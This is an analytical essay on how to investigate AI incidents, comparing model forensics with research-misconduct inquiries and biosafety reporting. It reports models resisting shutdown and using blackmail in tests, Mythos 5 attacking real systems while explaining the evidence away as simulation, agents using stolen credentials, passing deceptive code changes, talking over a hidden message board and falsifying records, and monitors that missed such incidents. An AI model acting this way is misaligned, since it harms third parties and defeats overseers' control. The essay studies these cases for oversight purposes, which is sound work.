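Even a perfect record of what a model did doesn't establish why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a harmful action. It calls the action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and trying only to make a program faster, requiring human approval for deletions would probably be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the approval requirement, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

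The post bases its case for investigating first on ten alarming behaviours that had less alarming explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once researchers told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86 per cent of test runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18 per cent after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its own goals, though the remaining blackmail still seems alarming.

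The researchers also ran an investigation of their own. They gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a small programming job that it could not submit until it had fixed many old errors. In 13 per cent of runs it found a way round the errors, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work they would be. The researchers tested a prediction from each possible motive. If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes say that another programmer ought to leave the errors alone, but it never did. If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it might choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, but it showed no preference for one. They concluded that the model really was avoiding work and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though the model might have recognised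 the last test as a test.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July report, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to have attacked real systems in the belief that the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had tested that explanation with six methods and changed its mind. It was most worried about the PyPI incident, in which Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

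**Reading the chain of thought.** The July view was based mainly on the model's chain of thought. CyberScoop reported at the time that Mythos 5 had treated a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation. In September Anthropic counted how the model had described the results of its actions. It called them part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time and did not address whether they were real in another 27 per cent. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times. Once, it then reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, but decided that it was probably in a simulation after all.

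So far this reasoning fits the July explanation. But a model does not write down everything that influences it, and Anthropic compared the reasoning with the judgements of separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw each result on its own, without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but during the run it had explained them away.

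**Asking follow-up questions.** The investigators cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Possible harm was acknowledged in 27 per cent of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

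The model produces answers of this kind afresh under new conditions, so they are not testimony. They also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said in 75 per cent of answers that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked a somewhat leading question, about who exactly had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

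In **resampling with changed evidence**, the investigators edited what the model had just seen and reran it many times from that point in the transcript. This tests causes more directly. If a false belief was driving Mythos 5, correcting the belief should have reduced the harmful actions. At the point where the model was about to adopt the PyPI plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. This result was the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The model dropped the original plan only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

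The model also seemed more likely to continue a course of action once it had started. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The same method revealed differences between incidents that had looked alike. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, and further proof made almost no difference. It approached the site in about 69 per cent of reruns without the proof and 67 per cent with it. A notice on the site denying permission cut this to 23 per cent, and a stronger message from the operator cut it to zero. The internal research model had received some credit in July for stopping when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The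 original stop may have been luck, although a small chance of stopping at each step could add up over a long run.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. In the reruns, a Claude model simulated many of the tool responses. The reruns also began partway through the misconduct, and the earlier misconduct may have pushed the model under investigation to continue.

**Looking inside the model.** Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. One of Anthropic's tools turns these into a short written description. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, but at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might reflect doubt that the model did not state, but the tool can also produce false descriptions. Some descriptions said the model was "building a justification for continuing", which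 may just be an accurate summary of the text it was writing. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and it would not support much on its own.

**Replicating the incident in a simulation.** Anthropic built artificial exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. This is fairly good evidence that the original run was not a fluke. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the automated auditor running the exercises was actively trying to provoke misconduct. Any model that believed it was in a simulation was also correct, so its actions may not show what it would do in a real system.

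Comparisons between models are more reliable, but they also depend on the test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox in a second set of tests, although Anthropic's chart shows 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 70 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

**Searching the training data.** Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for similar reasoning in records of the models' training. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes and did not become more common during training, so training was probably not rewarding them consistently. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that nothing was real. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites in those tasks really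 were fake, and the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

Anthropic found no single root cause. It tested one possible cause by taking a half-trained version of the model and continuing its training with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, such as accepting that a task is impossible. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

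Anthropic's September explanation was that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Yet Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is odd, since that experience did little to prevent the mistake in July. It seems safer to use a model's reasoning to suggest explanations and reruns to test them, as the Kimi investigation did.

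Whether Mythos 5 was misaligned depends partly on the definition. Anthropic says it was, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the forensics post uses the word only for a system that knows it is violating the user's intent. The resampling result matters more than the label for choosing a repair, because it shows that convincing Mythos 5 it was probably on the real internet would not have been enough to stop it.

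### What a first report can safely say

Anthropic's July report gave a general warning that details might change, but this didn't help readers much because it applied equally to the firmest and the weakest claims. The claim that the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation is still true, but Anthropic had not yet done the experiments needed to support the claim that the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation.

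A preliminary report can therefore give the actions, the dates, the known harm and what the model wrote, and state that the reason is not yet established. It could also name the tests under way. Factual details will still need correcting. The day after publishing its September assessment, Anthropic changed the time the PyPI package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one. Both corrections made the incidents look less serious, so early accounts can also err against the institution. But "operational failure" was the explanation that called for the easiest repair and reflected best on the company's model, and an institution should be especially suspicious of such an explanation when it wants to publish it.

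### AI agents as analysts

Human investigators got much of this evidence through other AI systems. The outside team at OpenAI had six days on the premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Greenblatt says the team could not have done the work in that time without the agents, but also describes problems with relying on them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check.

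The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other attackers had approved the change. The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the attackers were the same model, so they were relying on it to judge its own copies. The investigators found no specific lie but were not confident that they would have detected one.

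Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem, because AI graders sorted most of its results and staff could not check them all. It is most confident in comparisons, such as those between edited and unedited reruns, since a grader that is too strict will be too strict on both sides. The monitor that missed the PyPI incident flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed it. But with the reasoning hidden, the same monitor would have missed the internal research model's incident, which it caught only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. Analysts would do better to have AI read each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and then examine by hand the cases where the two readings disagree.

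### Causes beyond the model

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR has proposed for these investigations. The list begins with which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning developed. Investigators should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To trace the behaviour's origins, investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would remove the cause. Answering these last questions would require access to training data and, ideally, experiments that retrain a model without some of that data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests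 narrower early ones to establish basic facts.

The inquiry at OpenAI covered seven questions, nearly all about the agents' conduct. Six resembled METR's, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether worse conduct was possible. The inquiry did find out what the agents were trying to do. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they went to Hugging Face for clues about how to fool a check on their methods that OpenAI had never implemented.

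Impossible tasks also appear in at least two of Anthropic's four incidents, where the models had lost contact with their targets. A developer that examines one incident at a time could easily miss this pattern. An impossible task is also a fault in the test, so the investigation extends to the people who design and approve the tests.

Ezell and colleagues borrow from an aviation scheme that has separate levels for organisational influences and poor supervision, but their own three categories describe the agent and its surroundings, with no separate category for either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) starts with the organisation, treating an AI company as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give orders and receive feedback. Harm can result even when every part works as designed. For example, an alarm that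 takes 30 minutes to reach somebody is of little use against an agent that can do its damage in ten. Safeguards can also weaken through many small, reasonable changes that nobody reviews together.

Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks and regulations to model a generic company that lets AI agents work on its own code. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but much less detailed about who makes decisions. They included no role responsible for reporting incidents and none with authority to pause or restrict a system. One role could widen a deployment, but none could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have such people without disclosing it, and that other analysts might model the system differently.

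This approach fits some of the 2026 evidence better than a study of the model alone. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) emphasizes the misunderstanding that left the test environment online, which no experiment on Claude could have uncovered. The training of Mythos 5 is a less obvious example. Anthropic made two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

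Nobody seems to have broken a rule, and each step was defensible given the evidence at the time. An investigator would find none of this in a transcript. Other records are therefore worth keeping, including release decisions and the test results behind them, agreements with contractors about who checks what, and messages from on-call staff.

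## Can a research misconduct inquiry handle an AI incident?

A misconduct inquiry exists to establish whether somebody broke a rule, and nobody seems to have broken one when Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. A university might still use a misconduct inquiry after an AI incident, because it is probably the most detailed investigative procedure the university has. In the United States, federal regulations (42 CFR Part 93) prescribe most of the steps. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) replaced the 2005 version of these regulations, and institutions must follow it for any allegation they receive on or after 1 January 2026.

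### What counts as misconduct

The rule limits research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit.

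Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as research misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after commenters objected that it did not add clarity. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) now covers the subject but is not binding.

To find misconduct, an institution must show that a person departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. Recklessness here means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so a researcher who ignores a known risk that an agent will break into a hospital's network is not reckless in this sense.

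The rule covers alleged misconduct from the six years before the allegation, or earlier if the researcher has kept using the suspect data or public health is at stake. *Subpart A—General*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), limits the rule to biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The rule doesn't apply to a company that tests its own model with its own money. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American computer science, has a separate rule, *45 CFR 689.1* (2002). It has the same three offences and the same exception for honest error, but covers all fields of science and engineering, so it can apply to AI research that the foundation funds.

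### From allegation to federal review

Suppose a technician tells a university that a colleague invented blood-test results in a federally funded study. This is an allegation, however the technician communicates it. The university's research integrity officer must promptly assess whether it fits the definition of research misconduct, concerns research that the rule covers, and is specific enough to lead to evidence. If the officer decides to go no further, they must record the reasons in enough detail for a federal reviewer to check them later.

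If the allegation passes, the university sequesters the evidence, taking custody of the original records at the start so that nobody can alter them. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* says that the university should do this, whenever possible, before or when it tells the colleague about the allegation. The university must inventory the evidence and keep it secure. Copies are enough if they are substantially equivalent as evidence, and the regulation specifically allows copying data from shared instruments.

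The university then holds an inquiry to decide only whether the case deserves a full investigation. It cannot find anybody guilty at this stage. The university has 90 days to complete the inquiry. The Department of Health and Human Services raised the limit from 60 days after several commenters asked for more flexibility. The colleague, whom the rule calls the respondent, can comment on the inquiry report.

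The investigation must begin within 30 days of the decision to hold it and finish within 180 days of starting, unless the federal government grants an extension. Investigators must interview the respondent, the complainant and anyone else known to have relevant information, and must transcribe the interviews. The respondent may not attend other people's interviews but receives the transcripts, and has 30 days to respond to the draft report. A senior official, who cannot be the integrity officer, then makes a written decision.

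The record goes to the Office of Research Integrity, which is part of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. Under the eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the office can close the case, settle it, make its own finding or send the institution back to fix gaps. Penalties include reprimands, compulsory supervision and loss of a grant, and the respondent has 30 days to contest them. The office can also act against an institution that handles allegations badly. In serious cases, it can revoke the assurance of compliance that the institution needs to receive Public Health Service money.

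*Verfahren zur Feststellung eines wissenschaftlichen Fehlverhaltens* (Ernst, 2025) is the final report on a misconduct case at the University of Zurich. Ernst, the university's integrity officer, addressed it in confidence to the university's own leadership, whereas an American university must send its record to a federal office. Zurich later published the report with some passages blacked out to protect personal data.

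### Applying the rule to an AI incident

In the invented company case, where a model logged in to a stranger's cloud storage, the process would stop at the assessment. The model should not have been in the account, but nobody made up, altered or copied any research. The same is true of the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition of misconduct does not include causing harm, and under the federal rule officials consider the impact on other people only later, when they choose a penalty.

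A misconduct inquiry could get a little further with the fish case. If the National Science Foundation had paid for the survey, an integrity officer could read the 600 overwritten entries as made-up data that somebody recorded. But the federal health rule defines a respondent as an individual, and an agent hardly fits the foundation's rule any better. The inquiry would have to turn to the doctoral student and show that the student knew the agent might record estimates as observations and did not care. The broken read-only access and the shared login are evidence of carelessness about permissions, not of disregard for that risk, so the inquiry would probably end without a finding.

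Misconduct becomes more likely after the incident. If the student learns what the agent did and then publishes an analysis that presents the 600 estimates as the museum's observations, that is knowing falsification. A company researcher who reports a misleading success rate by dropping the runs in which an agent cheated has omitted results in the way the definition describes, though the federal rules would apply only if the work was federally funded. Transcripts of an experiment are probably research records too, so editing one before publication could count as misconduct. Destroying records after learning of an allegation is itself evidence of misconduct.

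Recklessness may also come to matter more. A researcher who knows that OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, but still publishes results from unchecked logs that an agent could rewrite, is at least close to being indifferent to a known risk of falsification. Misconduct committees will have to decide how much checking is normal in the field, but AI research has no settled practice yet.

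Silence is harder to treat as research misconduct. A group that never tells the museum has hidden the incident, but it may not have misreported any research. A university can still punish this, because the eCFR text expressly lets institutions have standards of conduct that differ from the federal ones. It would have to adopt such a standard before the incident, since it could hardly charge a student under a rule written afterwards.

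### The ethics board's route

The federal misconduct rule leaves the treatment of human subjects to other regulations. Those regulations require institutions that do federally supported research on people to have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the ethics board, the institution's officials and the federal government. Guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections describes such a problem as one that is unexpected, at least possibly related to the research, and a sign of greater risk than people had recognised. It suggests reporting a serious adverse event to the board within a week and any other unanticipated problem within two.

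Human-subjects reporting suits AI incidents much better than a misconduct inquiry does. It is quick, nobody has to prove fault, and the words "or others" cover bystanders. But an AI experiment may not qualify, because the regulations define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A test of whether a model can break into a network is research on a model and has no human subjects. It therefore normally has no approved protocol and no board to report to, and nobody is responsible for protecting the network's owner.

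The results can be arbitrary. The ecology group's 140 unwanted emails don't count as a problem affecting others because the group was only counting fish, but they might well have counted if it had also been interviewing anglers.

Researchers may also never consult an ethics board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a 2021 review of studies using data from the discussion site Reddit found that only 13.9 per cent mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. This is weak evidence of evasion, since reading public posts may not need approval and a paper can leave out a review that took place.

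### The Zurich experiment

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed an AI experiment on people, but the experiment still went badly. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Researchers placed AI-run accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive, and the researchers used these deltas to measure success. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments.

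According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks other users could no longer see posts from 21 of them, and the researchers continued with the other 13. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers used a second model to guess each member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, so that the first could tailor its arguments. The researchers say they checked every comment for harm.

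The researchers argued in their defence that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI would not ask for consent either. The first point is a real scientific problem, but the forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anybody. The Zurich case was also simpler for the university than one in which an agent exceeds its instructions. The AI did what its operators wanted, and the researchers' plan was unauthorised because the forum bans undisclosed AI.

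The ethics committee had looked at the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice was not legally binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data. They later maintained that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical, which is hard to reconcile with the university's account.

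The researchers had also changed the experiment partway through. The forum's moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The committee may therefore never have considered a design that involved guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics.

The moderators learned of this in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them, as planned, to disclose it. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review how the study got approval, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The chair of the faculty's ethics committee replied that a careful investigation had taken place, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee would be stricter.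 The committee had no legal power to prevent publication. The university also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

The committee that handled the complaint had also reviewed the study, and part of the complaint was about that review. Under the American rule, a misconduct panel would have had to address such a conflict before starting its work.

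The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Three days of publicity achieved more than the complaint had. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university was promising to investigate in detail, although it had already told the moderators that an investigation was over.

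The university's procedures could not stop the study beforehand, and the committee apparently did not know that its advice had gone unheeded. The forum's members learned of the study from the moderators, not through the university's procedures. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university kept the researchers' names and department private. This protected individuals but made it harder to see who was responsible. Even Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, told SWI swissinfo.ch that her office did not know whether the university or individual researchers had run the study, and she had not opened a formal investigation.

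An American misconduct inquiry would have done no better. The accounts' posts deceived the forum's members, but the researchers' count of deltas could still be accurate, and a paper that openly described the deception would not falsify anything.

### How well do misconduct inquiries work?

Outsiders have no good way to count the allegations that institutions wrongly dismissed, partly because so many cases stay private. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed letting its integrity office publish notices of institutional proceedings that did not lead to a federal finding, but removed the proposal after many commenters objected, citing confidentiality and regulatory overreach. Outsiders therefore see mainly the federal findings and settlements.

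Misconduct proceedings can be slow. An American inquiry and investigation can take 300 days without any extension, if the university uses the full 90 days for the inquiry, 30 days before the investigation and 180 days for the investigation itself. The initial assessment, any appeal and the federal review add to that total. The case Ernst reported on in Zurich has a file number from 2024 and a final report dated 22 October 2025, so it probably took at least nine months.

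The work is also expensive. The Department of Health and Human Services estimated the annual paperwork for 230 institutions at about 960 hours each, or $24.5 million in total. Recording and transcribing interviews is the largest item, at 300 hours. A large university can manage this, but a laboratory with six people and one AI agent would struggle.

A misconduct inquiry also leaves institutions to judge themselves. The rule bars anyone with an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict from investigating, but it is much less strict about the institution, which runs the case even though it has grants and a reputation to lose. Federal review partly makes up for this, because the Office of Research Integrity can demand more evidence or have the Department take over the proceedings. But an institution that dismisses an allegation at the assessment stage only has to keep its reasons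 on file, and the office may never look at them.

### What to borrow and what to leave

Sequestration, or taking custody of the evidence, is the best part of the procedure. An institution used to doing this early would have copied the OpenAI agents' message board on 27 June, not three weeks later. The allowance for shared instruments also suits a computing cluster that other people are still using. But under the misconduct rule, custody begins only after an allegation has passed assessment, and by then an agent's temporary files may be gone. For an AI incident, the institution has to take custody at the first alert and block both the agent and the staff from accessing the evidence.

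The eCFR text requires institutions to keep sequestered evidence for seven years after a case ends, which would be ample for an agent's transcripts.

The conflict rules are also worth copying, especially the rule that the person who runs an inquiry cannot also decide its outcome. The regulation lets institutions too small to investigate without a conflict of interest agree with the federal office to report every allegation to it and get help with the process. AI laboratories have no such office, but a small one could make a similar arrangement with another university in advance. The regulation also requires institutions that hold a joint proceeding to name one of them to lead it. Anthropic and Irregular could have benefited earlier from a similar rule, with one of them named to lead the checking of the connections.

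People whose decisions are under review should see the evidence and be able to respond to it. OpenAI's on-call staff, for instance, may have had reasons on 27 June that were never logged. Victims need at least as much, and the misconduct rule is a bad model for this because it doesn't require a university to tell even the complainant whether an inquiry led to an investigation. The museum can't repair its database with so little information.

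I would add the humble written note explaining why nothing more was done.

An integrity officer who closes a case must record reasons that someone unfamiliar with it could check. If OpenAI's responders had been required to do the same when they let the run continue on 27 June, the leaders of the July response could have read about the message board in that record.

An AI incident investigation should not adopt the misconduct inquiry's focus on individual guilt. A misconduct report that recommends a finding must name the person responsible, which in the fish case leads everyone to focus on the student rather than the shared login. The requirement to name someone also makes the student less likely to mention the login. Because of this risk, other industries pair their inquiries with a just-culture policy that protects people who report honest mistakes.

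An institution should treat the confidentiality of an accused person's name separately from that of the incident. Keeping the name private until there is a finding is fair, but the American rule does not prevent a university from saying straight away that published data may be unreliable. The university could therefore warn the museum on the first morning without naming anybody. An institution that keeps the whole event confidential because one person's conduct is in question goes further than the rule requires.

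People at risk also cannot wait the 300 days that an American inquiry may take. AISI published its incident report a week after its alert. The misconduct rule has an emergency provision that requires an institution to notify the federal office immediately if public health or safety is at risk, if research should stop, or if there are reasonable signs that somebody broke the law. Most of the 2026 incidents would have met at least one of these conditions on the day of discovery, so institutions would ordinarily have to start with the emergency provision when an incident involves experimental AI. The integrity officer could join later if there is evidence that somebody altered a record or misreported a result.

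## What does biosafety incident reporting require, and does it work?

Biosafety rules may require a laboratory to report a spill or needle prick the same day, before anyone knows whether a person has fallen ill or who was at fault. A misconduct inquiry, by contrast, starts with an accusation and can take most of a year. Biosafety also resembles AI testing because staff deliberately keep something dangerous in a confined space to study it.

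### Two sets of American rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, publishes guidelines for work with genetic material that scientists have recombined or made artificially. The April 2024 edition (NIH, 2024) replaced all earlier ones. An institution covered by the guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. The committee reviews the riskier experiments before they begin, so if an accident happens, it already knows what material the experiment used.

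Most reports to NIH are due within 30 days. According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), this deadline covers significant problems, violations of the NIH guidelines, and significant research-related accidents and illnesses. Some accidents must be reported immediately, depending on the laboratory's containment level. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes four levels, from level 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for microbes that frequently kill and have no vaccine. A level 2 laboratory must report immediately if a spill or accident clearly exposed somebody, and a level 3 or 4 laboratory must do so even if exposure was only possible. For example, if a tube breaks and nobody can tell whether a colleague across the room inhaled anything, a level 3 laboratory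 has to contact NIH at once, but a level 2 laboratory does not.

Virginia Tech's *Incident Reporting*, a page of instructions for the university's staff, requires an immediate report to the local biosafety committee as well as to NIH. The University of Louisville's *Investigating and Reporting Potential Violation(s) of National Institutes of Health Guidelines* requires suspected violations to go straight to the committee's chair, the director of environmental health and safety and the biosafety officer, who have two business days to pick another committee member and form an investigating group. Staff therefore don't have to argue about who handles a case, which was the first difficulty with the invented fish agent.

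A second, stricter set of rules covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Anyone who wants to work with one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture. These rules are law, with inspections and possible fines, whereas the NIH guidelines are a condition of funding.

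A laboratory must notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately of any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A loss is a failure to account for the material, and it must be reported even if the missing vial turns up later. A release means that the agent exposed a worker or got past the primary barriers, such as a sealed cabinet, whether or not anyone falls ill. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in May 2025, the laboratory can give the first notice of a release by telephone, fax or email, and must submit a written form for a theft or loss within seven calendar days. The program's *FAQ* confirms the same deadline for a release and explains that staff can open the form with the first notice and add details as they learn them.

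The list of select agents that laboratories must report on has changed recently, though the duty to report has not. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025), a series of notices to laboratories, records that five agents were removed from the list on 16 January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. In September 2026 the two agencies that run the program proposed a separate form for reporting the discovery of an unregistered select agent, according to WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Until now, people have reported these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases.

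In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill. In 2023, it counted 215 releases and one sick worker.

Laboratories registered to handle select agents sent 83 of the 273 reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, typically clinical ones where someone opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns afterwards that it contained a select agent. Unregistered laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, so the programme would have missed nearly all of the people exposed if only registered laboratories had to report.

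The number of reports will probably fall from 2025 whether or not laboratories become more careful, because they no longer have to report accidents with the delisted *Brucella* species to the programme. American laboratories identified one of these species 161 times in human samples in 2024.

### What Canada collects

Canada has a single national system for all but the mildest pathogens. Every licensed facility must report an exposure to the Public Health Agency of Canada without delay, through an online form that will not accept a report with required fields missing. The facility sends a follow-up report with root causes and corrective actions. Agency staff check the reports and publish the results every year.

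*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) has the latest full figures. Facilities sent 185 reports of all kinds in 2024, of which 71 were confirmed exposures, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones. Follow-up reports ruled out another 31 suspected exposures, which is an acceptable number of false alarms if incidents are to be reported early.

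Reporting has also become faster. The median time from an accident to its report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024. The slowest report in 2024 took 57 days, while one in 2018 took more than five years.

It is harder to say whether Canadian laboratories have become safer. There were 67.5 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024, compared with an average of 55.5 over the previous eight years, but the difference could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues suggest that staff may know the reporting process better after years of training and webinars. A rise could therefore reflect more accidents, better reporting or both. The agency also can't calculate a rate per worker because it doesn't know how many people work in each facility.

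The published root causes are less informative than they look. Facilities blamed "human factors" in 62 per cent of exposures, a category that includes slips, lapses of concentration and cutting corners. Managers can hardly eliminate lapses of concentration. Facilities cited 2.35 causes per exposure on average, and the more useful ones were faulty or missing procedures (38 per cent), equipment (34 per cent) and training (32 per cent). The best finding came from the written descriptions, which showed that staff often examined cultures on an open bench because they did not yet know that the cultures contained a dangerous microbe. Managers can address this by having staff open all unidentified cultures inside a safety cabinet.

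### Failures at CDC and Texas A&M

CDC helps run the American programme, but in 2014 its own laboratories had two serious accidents. In one of them, in June, staff in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a method that did not reliably kill them, then passed the samples to colleagues who were not equipped for live anthrax. On 13 June someone noticed growth on a plate that should have been sterile. Dozens of employees might have inhaled spores, though none fell ill. CDC told the public within a week and published its investigation on 11 July.

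By then a second accident had come to light. Earlier that year, CDC's influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a far deadlier strain, and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. The poultry researchers grew suspicious when their chickens died, and they told CDC's influenza staff on 23 May. The staff confirmed the mistake, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it until July, more than six weeks later. They had spent much of that time dealing with the anthrax accident, unaware of this one. Similarly, in July 2026 OpenAI's leaders repaired a server without knowing that other staff had already seen agents using it as a message board. In both institutions, the report stopped with people who knew the technical facts but not why someone higher up would need them.

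The lesson from the anthrax incident didn't reliably reach other labs either. Less than a year later, the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah found that it had been shipping live anthrax, again because staff had not fully killed the bacteria.

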